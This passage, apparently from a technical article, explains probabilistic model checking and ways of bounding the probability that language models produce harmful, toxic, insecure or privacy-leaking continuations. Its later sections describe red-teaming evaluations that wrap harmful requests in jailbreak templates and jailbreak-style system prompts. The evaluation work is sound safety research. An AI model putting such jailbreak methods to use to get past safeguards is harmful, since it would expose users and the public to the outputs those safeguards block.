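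The program then combines the chain and the automaton into a larger Markov chain, called their product. *Probabilistic Model Checking via Families of Deterministic and Unambiguous Finite Automata* (2026) gives the standard definition of this product, whose states are pairs (s, q) of a chain state s and an automaton state q. The product moves from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the chain's probability P(s, s′) if the labels of s′ take the automaton from q to q′, and with probability 0 otherwise. The automaton also reads the labels of the chain's initial state before the first move.

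The product reduces the temporal formula to a question about reaching certain pairs. Let x be the probability that an agent in a "waiting" pair eventually violates the rule. Reading a file leaves it waiting, a deletion violates the rule, and a confirmation or the end of the run makes a violation impossible:

x = 0.4x + 0.1

So x = 1/6, and the agent obeys the rule with probability 0.833. If the formula used "until" instead of "weak until", the only change to the table would be that "waiting" no longer accepts, and the probability would drop to 0.5.

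PCTL can handle this formula without an automaton, since it contains a single temporal operator. A stricter rule, that every deletion needs its own confirmation, does need the extra memory. The automaton has the same three states, but a deletion now leads from "confirmed" back to "waiting". Let x and y be the probabilities of an eventual violation from "waiting" and "confirmed":

x = 0.4x + 0.3y + 0.1

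y = 0.7y + 0.1x

The second equation gives y = x/3, and the first then gives x = 0.2. The stricter rule holds with probability 0.8.

The automaton must be deterministic, meaning that each sequence of labels takes it along exactly one path. If one run of the chain could follow two accepting paths, the product would count its probability twice. *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems* (2020) obtains such an automaton by translating the LTLf formula into first-order logic and passing the result to the program MONA. The paper then builds the product of the automaton and an MDP, and computes the highest probability of reaching an accepting state.

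Translating an LTLf formula into a deterministic automaton can produce a large number of states. "The tenth step is a warning" needs only a counter, but "the tenth step from the end is a warning" requires at least 1,024 states. Because the run could end at any step, the automaton's state must record which of the last ten steps were warnings, and there are 2¹⁰ possibilities. In the worst case, the number of states is doubly exponential in the formula's length.

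### Graded formulas

LTL[F] is a graded logic that adds functions such as averages to temporal logic. *Formally Reasoning About Quality* proves that an LTL[F] formula with n operators and propositions has at most 2ⁿ possible values. A proposition has two values, and a function has at most one for each combination of its inputs. "Until" always takes a value that one of its parts already has, so it adds no new ones, however long the run. The number can still be large. For example, a formula that averages the first of n propositions with the average of the second and the rest, and so on, has at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ values.

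With finitely many values, we can ask an ordinary true-or-false question about each. The article's example of a formula that penalises vacuous success adapts well to the rule about self-harm referrals:

G(sign → F≤3 referral) ∧ ¬(0.75 · G ¬sign)

If the user shows no sign of self-harm, the second part has the value 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, which limits the grade of the whole formula. The grade is therefore 1 if a sign appears and every sign leads to a timely referral, 0.25 if no sign appears, and 0 if a referral is missing or late. Each case corresponds to an ordinary temporal formula. In the section on templates, 1 per cent of conversations contain a sign and 60 per cent of those get a timely referral. With these figures, the grades 1, 0.25 and 0 have probabilities 0.006, 0.99 and 0.004, and the expected grade is 0.2535. The distribution shows how rarely a sign appears, whereas the ordinary formula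 gives only a probability of 0.996.

The article proves that such a translation exists for every LTL[F] formula and every set of grades, but the ordinary formula can be exponentially longer. It therefore recommends building the automaton directly. Each state assigns a value to every part of the formula, and the program creates states only as needed.

Faella and colleagues use a similar automaton for QLTL, where the labeller supplies the graded scores. On a Markov chain, it gives the probability of each possible grade, and hence the expected grade. No two states of the automaton accept the same run, so it doesn't need a computationally demanding conversion to a deterministic one. It has at most kⁿ states, where k is the number of different scores and n is the number of subformulas. A labeller that rates text in steps of 0.1 has 11 possible scores, so a formula with five subformulas needs up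 to 161,051 states. Rounding finer scores to the nearest tenth keeps the automaton manageable and changes the final grade by at most 0.05.

This approach doesn't work with discounting, which allows infinitely many grades. If "eventually" loses a tenth of its value per step, the possible grades are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. In 2008, Faella and colleagues left open how to check discounted formulas, and in 2014 Almagor and colleagues solved the problem for thresholds. Suppose we only want to know whether discounted "eventually harm" is at least 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is 0.531 and 0.9⁷ is 0.478, harm has to occur by step 6, so we can check the ordinary formula F≤6 harm instead. In general, once the discount has fallen below the threshold, later events can't change the verdict, so a finite automaton is enough. Its size depends on the discount. For a threshold of 0.01, a factor of 0.9 per step requires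 looking 43 steps ahead, while the slower discount 1/(i+1) requires 99.

This method doesn't give the exact value of a discounted formula. Computing that value remains an open problem, according to *Formally Reasoning About Quality*. But repeated threshold checks can approximate it as closely as we like, for instance by testing 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result.

Model checking is decidable for a logic that can either average two formulas or discount them, but undecidable for one that can do both, even with a single discount function. The proof uses a formula to simulate a machine with two counters, as in the proof for frequency LTL. Multiplying a discounted formula by a constant keeps model checking decidable.

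Averages over time need separate treatment. *Quantitative Language Automata* (Henzinger, Kebis and colleagues, 2025) studies automata that attach a number to each step and combine the numbers into a long-run average or a discounted sum. If the automaton is deterministic, a program can compute the expected value over the runs of a Markov chain in polynomial time. An evaluator could use this to find the average harm score per turn in a dialogue of unlimited length. If the automaton can read the same run in several ways and the best reading counts, computing the expected long-run average is undecidable, and the problem for discounted sums is open.

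Fixing the horizon avoids the undecidability, as it does for the frequency logics, because a program can then compute the formula's value on every run of a finite chain in turn.

### How the cost grows

The table uses two standard complexity classes. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. All known algorithms for the hardest of these, the PSPACE-complete problems, take exponential time. 2EXPTIME contains the problems solvable in doubly exponential time. *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) gives the results for ordinary LTL.

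| Check | Cost |
|---|---|
| "Eventually" or "until" on a chain without loops | one pass over the transitions |
| PCTL on a Markov chain | polynomial |
| An LTLf or LTL[F] formula on one recorded run | polynomial |
| Probability of an LTL formula on a Markov chain | PSPACE-complete |
| Highest or lowest probability of an LTL formula on an MDP | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Lowest LTL[F] grade of any run of a system | PSPACE |
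| Expected QLTL grade on a Markov chain | polynomial in the chain, exponential in the formula |
| Threshold for a formula with exponential discounting | PSPACE-complete |
| Discounting combined with averages | undecidable |

Most of the exponential growth in computation comes from the formula, but safety requirements are usually short, and a rule with three or four operators rarely produces a large automaton. The size of the chain is the bigger problem for language models, because even an algorithm that is polynomial in the size of the chain is impractical when the chain has 10⁴⁷ states.

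Checking a given system is also much easier than designing one. Ohlmann and colleagues study how to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions in an MDP) that makes a PCTL formula true. If the policy must always choose the same action in the same state, the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. If the policy may use the whole history and choose actions at random, nobody knows whether any algorithm can solve the problem in general.

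### Estimating a probability from sampled runs

Statistical model checking avoids building the chain. The evaluator draws independent runs, checks the formula on each, and reports the share that satisfy it. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this share is likely to be from the true probability. For n independent runs, an error of ε or more has a probability of at most:

2 × e^(−2nε²)

To find the necessary sample size, we set this expression equal to δ, the risk we are willing to take, and solve for n:

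n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 and a confidence of 95 per cent, δ is 0.05 and n = 3.689 / 0.0002, which rounds up to 18,445 runs. Halving the error to 0.005 quadruples the number to 73,778. Keeping the error at 0.01 and raising the confidence to 99 per cent adds far fewer runs, for a total of 26,492. The size of the chain doesn't appear in the formula, so the same number of runs is enough for six states or for 10⁴⁷.

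Because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true probability, it often requires more runs than necessary. If the probability is near 0.245, the usual normal approximation gives an error of about 0.01 with only 7,100 runs. The difference is much greater for rare events. Estimating a probability of 0.001 to within 0.0001 takes about 184 million runs by Hoeffding's inequality and about 384,000 by the normal approximation, which is still a lot of text to generate and label.

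If the event never occurs in the sample, the estimate is 0, but the true probability may be higher. If the event has probability p per run, the probability that it never occurs in 1,000 runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 0.05 when p is about 0.003, so the 95 per cent upper limit on p is about 0.003. After n runs without an event, the limit is roughly 3/n. A developer who wants to show that the probability of harm is below 0.001 therefore needs about 3,000 runs, all harmless. The limit also assumes that the labels are correct. If the labeller misses half of all harmful answers, the limit for 1,000 runs doubles to about 0.006.

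### Sequential tests

Checking whether a probability is above or below a threshold often takes fewer runs than estimating it. In a sequential test, the evaluator looks at the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. The best-known such test is Wald's sequential probability ratio test. No test can distinguish a probability just below the threshold from one just above it, so the evaluator first chooses a zone around the threshold where either verdict is acceptable. For a threshold of 0.01, the zone might run from 0.005 to 0.015.

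The test keeps a running score that compares how likely the results so far would be at each end of the zone. A harmful run adds ln(0.015/0.005) ≈ 1.099, and a harmless run adds ln(0.985/0.995) ≈ −0.0101. If each kind of error may have a probability of about 5 per cent, the model fails when the score reaches 2.944 and passes when it reaches −2.944.

A model that produces no harm passes after 292 runs. A model with the running example's harm probability of 0.245 usually fails at its third harmful answer, after about 12 runs on average. The test takes longest when the true probability lies inside the zone, where its verdict means little. Because the test gives only a verdict, an evaluator who wants to publish the probability itself still needs a larger sample.

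The formula for a fixed sample size is not valid with this kind of early stopping. Someone who plans 18,445 runs but recalculates the result after each one, and stops as soon as the model seems to pass, has many chances to stop on a lucky streak, so the risk of a wrong verdict is higher than the stated 5 per cent.

### Exact computation or sampling

Exact computation is preferable when the chain is small enough to store and its probabilities are available. Computing a probability of one in a million takes no more work than computing one of 0.245, whereas sampling would need about three million runs without an event to show that a probability is below one in a million. Exact methods also suit nested formulas, because they compute the probability at every state in one calculation. Sampling would require a new set of runs from each state along each run. At 18,445 samples per step, a single run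 of 100 steps would need more than 1.8 million samples.

Sampling is preferable when the chain is too large to build, or when the evaluator can run the system but cannot see its probabilities, as with many commercial language models. It requires that the runs end or that the formula have a step limit. At 500 tokens per answer, 18,445 answers contain about 9.2 million tokens, which most developers can afford. The next section covers partial exploration of the token tree, which lies between the two methods.

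An evaluator can also combine sampling and exact computation by estimating the probabilities of a small Markov chain from samples, then using a program to solve the chain exactly. The result is still subject to the sampling error in those probabilities.

### PRISM and Storm

PRISM and Storm are free programs that carry out most of the exact methods above. Both need two inputs, a model and a property. The user can describe the model in PRISM's modelling language or supply files that list the states, transitions and labels. In that language, the retrying agent takes a few lines:

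```
dtmc
module agent
  s : [0..2] init 0;
  [] s=0 -> 0.6:(s'=0) + 0.3:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2);
  [] s>0 -> true;
endmodule
label "fail" = s=2;
```

The first line declares a discrete-time Markov chain. State 0 stands for trying, 1 for success and 2 for failure, and s′ is the next value of s. The answer for the property P=? [ F "fail" ] is 0.25, up to the chosen precision. For a property with a threshold, such as P<=0.3 [ F "fail" ], both programs return true or false. For an MDP, the user asks for the highest or lowest probability with Pmax=? or Pmin=?, and the programs can also return the choices that lead to it.

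PRISM and Storm both accept PCTL, LTL and reward properties. PRISM can also simulate runs and estimate a probability from them, with a fixed sample size or a sequential test. Storm reads several other model formats and has a Python interface, which helps when another program generates the chain. Quatmann and Katoen wrote in 2018 that both used ordinary value iteration by default, which does not guarantee a given precision. Users who need that guarantee may have to change the settings to interval iteration or exact arithmetic with fractions, which both programs offer.

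Somebody has to build the chain and label its states before using either program, because neither reads text or runs a language model. The programs can't detect a wrong label or a missing transition. They interpret LTL on infinite runs, so to check an LTLf formula, the user can build the product with its automaton separately, or add a proposition that marks the end of the run and rewrite the formula to refer to it. Graded scores have to be converted into true-or-false propositions first, as in the section on grading.

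## Checking the possible continuations of a prompt

A third option, between exact computation and sampling, is to build only part of the token tree and track how much probability lies outside it. Suppose a check finds harmful continuations with a total probability of 0.2 and leaves continuations with a total probability of 0.1 unexamined. The probability of harm is then between 0.2 and 0.3. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) points out that the lower limit is valid for any partial tree, however its branches were chosen. The upper limit also requires the unexplored mass, which is the total probability of everything the check left out.

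Three methods work this way: LLMCHECKER, Bounded Continuation Analysis and BEAVER. They differ mainly in which branches they build and whether they report the unexplored probability mass.

### The α-k rule

LLMCHECKER, the tool by Gross and colleagues, takes a prompt, a horizon of L tokens and two limits, α and k. It sorts the possible next tokens by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to at least α, up to a maximum of k tokens. The other tokens lead to a final state representing "something else". The tool repeats this for every text it kept until the texts are L tokens long, then passes the resulting Markov chain to Storm.

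Dropping continuations can make the computed probability of harm too low, as the six-state example chain shows. With α = 0.7 and k = 1, the tree keeps "refuse", which has probability 0.7, and drops "comply". After the refusal it keeps "safe" and drops "harm". Only the safe refusal remains, with probability 0.665, so the harm probability in this tree is 0, although the true value is 0.245. The unexplored mass is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335, so we can conclude only that the probability of harm lies between 0 and 0.335.

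With α = 0.8 and k = 2, the tree keeps everything except the harmful ending after a refusal. The harmful endings in the tree have a total probability of 0.21, and the unexplored mass is 0.035, so the probability of harm is between 0.21 and 0.245.

The label of the final state matters. If it counts as harmless, P=?[F harm] is a lower limit on the probability of harm, but P=?[G ¬harm] is an upper limit on the probability of safety. In the smallest tree, the second query returns 1, which looks like a proof that the model is safe. Giving the final state its own proposition, "rest", avoids the mistake, because two queries then return both ends of the interval:

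P=?[F harm] = 0

P=?[F (harm ∨ rest)] = 0.335

Nested formulas need such an interval at every state, as they do when a program only approximates the probabilities.

### How much probability the tree keeps

Let mᵢ be the total probability of the texts that the tree has kept after i tokens, so m₀ = 1. If the tree always reaches α, each text passes on at least a share α of its probability to the texts that continue it. So mᵢ₊₁ is at least α × mᵢ, and after L tokens:

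m_L ≥ α^L

With α = 0.8 and five tokens, this guarantees only 0.8⁵ = 0.33, so up to two thirds of the probability may be missing. The guarantee weakens quickly as the horizon grows:

| α | 5 tokens | 8 tokens | 32 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.0008 | 0.0000000002 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.034 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.37 |

To guarantee 0.9 over 100 tokens, α would have to be about 0.999, and the tree would need many more branches at each step.

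Kapoor and colleagues state the same guarantee and note that it fails when the tree reaches its cap of k tokens before their total probability reaches α. Suppose α = 0.99, k = 2, and the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. The tree then keeps only 0.7 of the probability at that step. If this happened at all eight steps, it would keep 0.7⁸ = 0.058 instead of the 0.92 in the table. When the cap prevents the tree from reaching α, raising α further has no effect.

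The program can report the exact unexplored mass, whether or not the cap binds, simply by adding up the probability it sends to the final state at each step. Neither Gross and colleagues nor Kapoor and colleagues publish this figure with their results, so readers have to rely on α^L, which applies only where the cap didn't bind.

### What LLMCHECKER found

Gross and colleagues first tested whether a few tokens carry most of the probability. The three most likely next tokens had a combined probability above 0.9 on average across 153 prompts for the Gemma models, while it took more tokens to reach the same level for Llama 2.

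They then checked short continuations of four openings at temperature 1. The table gives most of the results. The time includes both building the chain and checking it.

| Opening and query | α, k, L | Model | States | Time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The player won because": the text leans towards male terms at some step | 0.8, 15, 5 | Gemma-2B | 16,913 | 45 min | 0.0020 |
| | | Gemma-7B | 94 | 7 s | 0.0000 |
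| | | Llama-2-7B | 188,108 | 9.2 h | 0.0003 |
| | | Mistral-7B | 255,085 | 13.3 h | 0.0365 |
| | | Genstruct-7B | 28,528 | 55 min | 0.0224 |
| "Lolita, light of my life,": similarity to the novel is above 90 after five tokens | 0.9, 5, 5 | Gemma-2B | 1,843 | 93 s | 0.06 |
| | | Gemma-7B | 1,823 | 139 s | 0.33 |
| "The exam was": sentiment reaches at least +30 on a scale from −100 to 100 | 0.9, 5, 4 | Gemma-7B | 185 | 11 s | 0.10 |
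| | | Llama-2-7B | 690 | 2 min | 0.01 |
| "Our story": the text always stays above a readability score | 0.6, 3, 10 | Gemma-2B | 3,906 | 1 min | 0.0158 |
| | | Llama-2-7B | 20,953 | 31 min | 0.0000 |

With identical settings, the chain for Mistral has more than 2,700 times as many states as the one for Gemma-7B, because a chain's size depends on how widely the model spreads its probability. Checking five tokens of Mistral's output took more than 13 hours. Gross and colleagues say that Gemma-7B, like the older BERT, produced nothing useful for that opening, so its result of 0 isn't evidence of fairness.

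Four of the models were more likely to produce male terms than female ones. For Mistral, the probabilities were 0.0365 for male terms and 0.0030 for female terms. But up to 0.67 of the probability may lie outside the tree, where the balance between male and female terms could be different.

The same problem affects the comparison on copyright. Gemma-7B may well be more likely than Gemma-2B to continue with text close to the novel, but the published figures don't prove it. The reported probability is more than five times as high for Gemma-7B. However, with α = 0.9 and five tokens, up to 0.41 of the probability may be unexplored, even if the cap of five tokens never takes effect. The guaranteed intervals therefore overlap, at 0.06 to 0.47 for Gemma-2B and 0.33 to 0.74 for Gemma-7B.

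The readability results are the weakest. With α = 0.6 and ten tokens, the guarantee is 0.006. The final state evidently counts as unreadable, because otherwise the dropped tokens would have raised the results. A value near 0 may therefore mean only that the tree kept very little text. The sentiment results also conflict with the paper's description of Llama's text as predominantly negative. Llama's probability of clearly positive text was 0.01, compared with 0.003 for clearly negative text.

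In one comparison, using two tokens of Gemma-2B and α = 0.9, raising the limit k from 9 to 32,000 increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637 and the total time from half a minute to 11 minutes, but the probability of male terms rose only from 0.004 to 0.005. This suggests that the extra branches contained few male terms, though up to 0.19 of the probability was still unexplored.

For a question like the one about copyright, beam search scales better than the α-k rule. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses it to compute a lower bound on the probability that a model reproduces a given text almost word for word. Beam search keeps at most B partial continuations in total at each length, whereas the α-k rule allows k successors for every text, so the work grows in proportion to the length instead of exponentially.

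### Harmful continuations behind a refusal

Bounded Continuation Analysis, by Kapoor and colleagues, applies the α-k rule to harm, using a judge model to label the complete continuations. It uses backward induction for requirements about intermediate steps. It also extends all texts of the same length together on the graphics processor, so eight tokens take eight rounds of computation. LLMCHECKER, by contrast, extends the texts one after another.

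The stated settings are α = 0.99, k = 2 and L = 8, which allow at most 2⁸ = 256 continuations per prompt. Kapoor and colleagues used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers subjects such as malware, fraud and harassment. The table adds two models to the earlier comparison of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral. Harm mass is the total probability of the harmful continuations in the tree:

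| Model | Harmful answers with greedy decoding | Harm mass |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 0.002 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0% | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0% | 0.004 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0% | 0.211 |

Mistral's figure is strong evidence of harmful behaviour. Leaving aside errors by the judge, Mistral gives harmful continuations a probability of at least 0.211, since unexplored text can only raise the figure. The three low figures are weaker evidence of safety. The cap of two tokens per step probably often excludes tokens that the search would otherwise keep, so a model that spreads its probability over many wordings could have a low harm mass because its tree kept little of that probability.

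To test whether harm mass predicts what a model writes, Kapoor and colleagues combined 30 of the requests with 18 known jailbreak templates, texts that people wrap around a request to get past a model's safeguards. For each of the resulting 540 prompts per model, they sampled 100 answers and measured the share that a different classifier labelled harmful. They then ranked the prompts by harm mass and by this share, and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.72 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.61 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama. The link remained in a regression that accounted for some requests and templates producing more harm than others.

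Eight tokens therefore contain useful information about which prompts are dangerous, and using a second classifier makes it less likely that the two measures agree only because they share labelling mistakes. But a rank correlation depends only on order, so it would be the same if every harm mass were a tenth of the true probability. All 540 prompts also contained a jailbreak template, so the test doesn't cover plain requests, which produced the figures of 0.002 to 0.211.

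### Expanding the most probable text first

The α-k rule treats all texts alike, so it can spend as much work on a text with a probability of one in a million as on one with a probability of 0.5. BEAVER instead goes wherever most of the probability is. It keeps a list of unresolved texts, which at first contains only the empty answer, and repeats three steps:

1. Take the unresolved text with the highest probability.
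2. If the text is incomplete, run the model on it once to obtain the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and add each extended text to the list.
3. If the text is a complete answer, apply the labeller and record the answer as accepted or rejected.

The lower limit on the probability of an acceptable answer is the total probability of the accepted answers. The upper limit is 1 minus the total probability of the rejected ones. BEAVER stops when no unresolved text has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε, or when it reaches its maximum number of forward passes (single runs of the model in step 2).

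In the six-state chain, we can treat runs that end in "safe" as accepted and runs that end in "harm" as rejected:

| Step | Text | Probability | Action | Interval for a safe ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | 1 | extend | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | start, refuse | 0.7 | extend | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | start, refuse, safe | 0.665 | accept | 0.665 to 1 |
| 4 | start, comply | 0.3 | extend | 0.665 to 1 |
| 5 | start, comply, warn | 0.18 | extend | 0.665 to 1 |
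| 6 | start, comply, harm | 0.12 | reject | 0.665 to 0.88 |
| 7 | start, comply, warn, harm | 0.09 | reject | 0.665 to 0.79 |
| 8 | start, comply, warn, safe | 0.09 | accept | 0.755 to 0.79 |
| 9 | start, refuse, harm | 0.035 | reject | 0.755 to 0.755 |

The interval narrows to the exact value, 0.755, after four forward passes. A developer who only wants to know whether the probability of harm exceeds 0.1 could stop after step 6, when the upper bound on the probability of a safe ending falls below 0.9.

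The error can exceed the tolerance. With ε = 0.1, the procedure also stops after step 6, because the remaining texts have probabilities of 0.09, 0.09 and 0.035, each below the tolerance. Together they leave a gap of 0.215.

The interval contains the true probability at every step. Extending a text replaces it with its continuations, whose probabilities add up to its own, so every complete answer is accepted, rejected, still on the list, or a continuation of exactly one text on the list. The lower limit counts only the accepted answers, and the upper limit also counts every unresolved text as acceptable, so the true probability must lie between them. Extending a text changes neither limit, while labelling an answer raises the lower limit or lowers the upper one. The argument requires generation to end with probability 1, which a maximum length ensures.

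With this order, BEAVER also reaches tolerance ε in the fewest forward passes possible for a method that starts from the empty answer and extends one text per pass. Any such method has to extend every incomplete text with a probability above ε. BEAVER extends exactly those texts. It can do this because a text never becomes more probable when it gets longer.

But BEAVER's search order isn't always the fastest way to reach a verdict. Suppose a model has probability 0.51 of starting a stock refusal, which then continues for 30 almost certain tokens, and probability 0.49 of giving a harmful one-word answer. BEAVER processes the whole refusal before it checks the harmful word, which takes 32 forward passes. A method that happened to try the harmful word first would need two.

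A real vocabulary has around 150,000 tokens, so BEAVER doesn't store every extension. In the main experiments it kept at most 500 tokens per step, chosen to cover 0.99 of the probability, and at most 10,000 unresolved texts. It adds the probability of everything it drops to the upper limit, so the interval stays valid. The dropped probability averaged 0.0015 to 0.024, depending on the task.

The labeller reads only complete answers, but it can still check the order of events. It could split an answer into sentences, label each one and evaluate an LTLf formula such as ¬harm W warn on the sequence of labels. BEAVER would then bound the probability that the formula holds. In the paper's example of a model that writes shell commands, the optimisation for irreversible violations reduces the number of forward passes from eight to five and lowers the upper limit from 0.91 to 0.83.

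### Email addresses, insecure code and toxic text

The BEAVER study tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. In the first, the model sees five names with their email addresses and has to supply a sixth person's address. An answer fails if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. In the second, the model continues C or C++ code, and the answer fails if it matches a rule for insecure code. In the third, the model continues a sentence, and the answer fails if a classifier gives any prefix of it a toxicity score of at least 0.5. Each prompt includes a system prompt designed to provoke a violation. Answers could be up to 16 tokens long in the first task and 32 in the others.

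A prompt counts as risky if the interval shows that the probability of a violation is above 0.1, safe if the interval shows that it is at most 0.1, and open otherwise. Each cell gives the numbers of risky, safe and open prompts out of 300.

| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
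| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

No model is safest on every task. Qwen3-4B has the fewest risky prompts for toxic text, but slightly more than Qwen3-30B-A3B for insecure code. The email task is the easiest to resolve, because a few addresses have most of the probability. It took 15 to 26 forward passes per prompt, and the average interval was at most 0.043 wide. These answers may not be leaks of memorised data, because the rule doesn't distinguish an address the model memorised from one it inferred from the pattern in the five examples.

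On the other two tasks, verifying a prompt took about two minutes, and many prompts stayed open. Lowering the tolerance ε leaves fewer prompts open but takes much more computation. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 cut open prompts from 176 to 99 but raised the average number of forward passes from 219 to 6,126.

The study compared BEAVER with a sampling-based verifier, which draws complete answers, labels each distinct one, and adds its exact probability to the accepted or rejected total. With the same budget, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts for toxic text, with 4.4 times fewer forward passes. For insecure code, it certified 1.2 times as many, with 1.5 times fewer passes. On email addresses, the two gave nearly the same verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many passes because it kept drawing the same few addresses.

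The comparison leaves out ordinary statistical model checking, which could settle many of the prompts that the sampling verifier left open. The budget of 2,500 forward passes is enough to generate 78 answers of 32 tokens. If 19 of them were harmful, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.15 to 0.35, which is enough to call the prompt risky. BEAVER's advantage is that its verdicts have no sampling error. This matters more when checking hundreds of prompts, because at 95 per cent confidence up to 15 of 300 intervals could be expected to miss the true value.

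Rare harm is harder for both approaches, so Nazeri and colleagues search for it deliberately. Their method compares the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless example answers and uses the difference to decide which branches to try first. If the difference is a poor guide, the search finds less harmful text, but the lower limit is still valid because it is the sum of the original probabilities of the harmful texts found.

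The BEAVER study ran its own implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' method on 50 prompts per task with two models. The method certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did in all four cases. For Gemma-3-12B on toxic text, it certified 20 and BEAVER certified 47. It can't certify any prompt as safe, because it gives no upper bound on the probability of harm. But the threshold of 0.1 suits BEAVER, which finds probable violations first. Nazeri and colleagues designed their method to find harm with a probability of one in a million, and the comparison doesn't show which method is better at that. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would leave most such text unresolved.

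### From one prompt to a distribution of prompts

A verdict on one prompt applies only to that exact wording. To cover more wordings, the BEAVER study defined a set of prompts for each task by combining each of 32 to 50 basic requests with 100 to 200 system prompts. It drew the 300 prompts at random from that set. The share of risky prompts in the sample gives a confidence interval for the share that BEAVER would certify as risky in the whole set.

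With 95 per cent confidence, at least 42 per cent of the prompts about email addresses are risky for every model. For insecure code the figure is at least 27 per cent. For toxic text it is at least 83 per cent for Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Llama, 26 per cent for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 14 per cent for Qwen3-4B. These percentages are statistical because they are estimated for the whole set from 300 prompts, but the result for each prompt still has no sampling error.

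These intervals count open prompts as not risky, so the lower end is a valid lower limit on the share of risky prompts, but the upper end is not a valid upper limit. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on insecure code, the interval is 0.27 to 0.38. However, 97 of the 300 sampled prompts were found to be risky and 146 were open, so as many as 243, or 81 per cent, could be risky. A developer who wants an upper limit has to count the open prompts as risky.

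The certificate also covers only the defined set of prompts. The system prompts come from a bank of jailbreak texts, and all the prompts about email addresses use variations of just one of these texts. A share of 42 per cent therefore doesn't mean ordinary users would see a leak in 42 per cent of their conversations. A developer could apply the same method to a random sample of real prompts, if those prompts reflect future use.

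### Short horizons

The longest continuations in these studies are 10 tokens for LLMCHECKER, 8 for the harm study and 32 for BEAVER. Many real answers are hundreds of tokens long.

Eight tokens are barely enough for "Sure, here is a guide to making". A judge that labels this text harmful is predicting what follows, so the harm mass is closer to the probability that the model begins to comply than to the probability that it finishes a harmful answer. In the six-state chain, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.245, respectively. A short horizon also misses answers that begin as refusals but turn harmful later. The opening still matters a great deal. Kapoor and colleagues cite research that found safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and their rank correlations are consistent with this.

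BEAVER works poorly on long answers because each one is improbable. If each token has a probability of 0.9 given the text before it, the probability of the whole text falls below 0.001 after 66 tokens. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would never reach the end of an answer that long. It could still certify a prompt as risky if violations appeared early, but it could hardly ever certify one as safe, because that requires complete answers.

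This problem occurs with refusals even within 32 tokens. In a test of two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request 103 times for one model and 301 times for the other. BEAVER certified the answers that could follow as safe in only 45 of the 103 cases and 1 of the 301, because a refusal can be worded in many ways and most of these wordings fall below the tolerance.

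The reasoning is far too long to explore, so as a compromise the same study sampled it 50 times for each of ten prompts per task and used BEAVER only for the short answer that follows. On the code task, the reasoning sometimes contained a draft that passed the security rules. BEAVER still certified the answer as risky in 22 per cent of these cases for one model and 49 per cent for the other. In the cases that the researchers inspected, the draft stopped before the insecure line, and the answer included it. The answer didn't contradict the draft, but an evaluator who read only the reasoning would have missed the problem.

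### Sampling settings and access to probabilities

All these probabilities depend on how the system samples tokens. Many deployed systems use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. The α-k rule applies both cutoffs without rescaling, so it drops exactly the tokens that a system with p = α and the same k would never produce.

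In the six-state chain, a system that used top-p sampling with p = 0.7 would always refuse and end safely, so its harm probability would be 0, the value that the smallest tree gave. For a system that samples from the full distribution, it is 0.245. A developer should therefore check the distribution that the product uses. That check isn't enough for someone who releases the weights, because anyone who downloads them can choose other sampling settings.

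BEAVER's main results are for the full distribution at temperature 1. The study also repeated the test of Qwen3-4B with other settings:

| Settings | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Forward passes | Toxic text: risky / safe / open | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, full distribution | 103 / 53 / 144 | 1,134 | 52 / 144 / 104 | 558 |
| Temperature 0.7, p = 0.8, k = 20 | 102 / 189 / 9 | 305 | 45 / 234 / 21 | 304 |
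| Greedy decoding | 85 / 215 / 0 | 27 | 31 / 269 / 0 | 17 |

The settings in the middle row resemble those of a typical product. With them, the check reaches a verdict on nearly every prompt with about a quarter to half of the computation, and most of the previously undecided prompts turn out to be safe. The number of risky prompts hardly changes for insecure code. With greedy decoding, 18 of the 103 risky prompts for code and 21 of the 52 for toxic text do not show up as risky.

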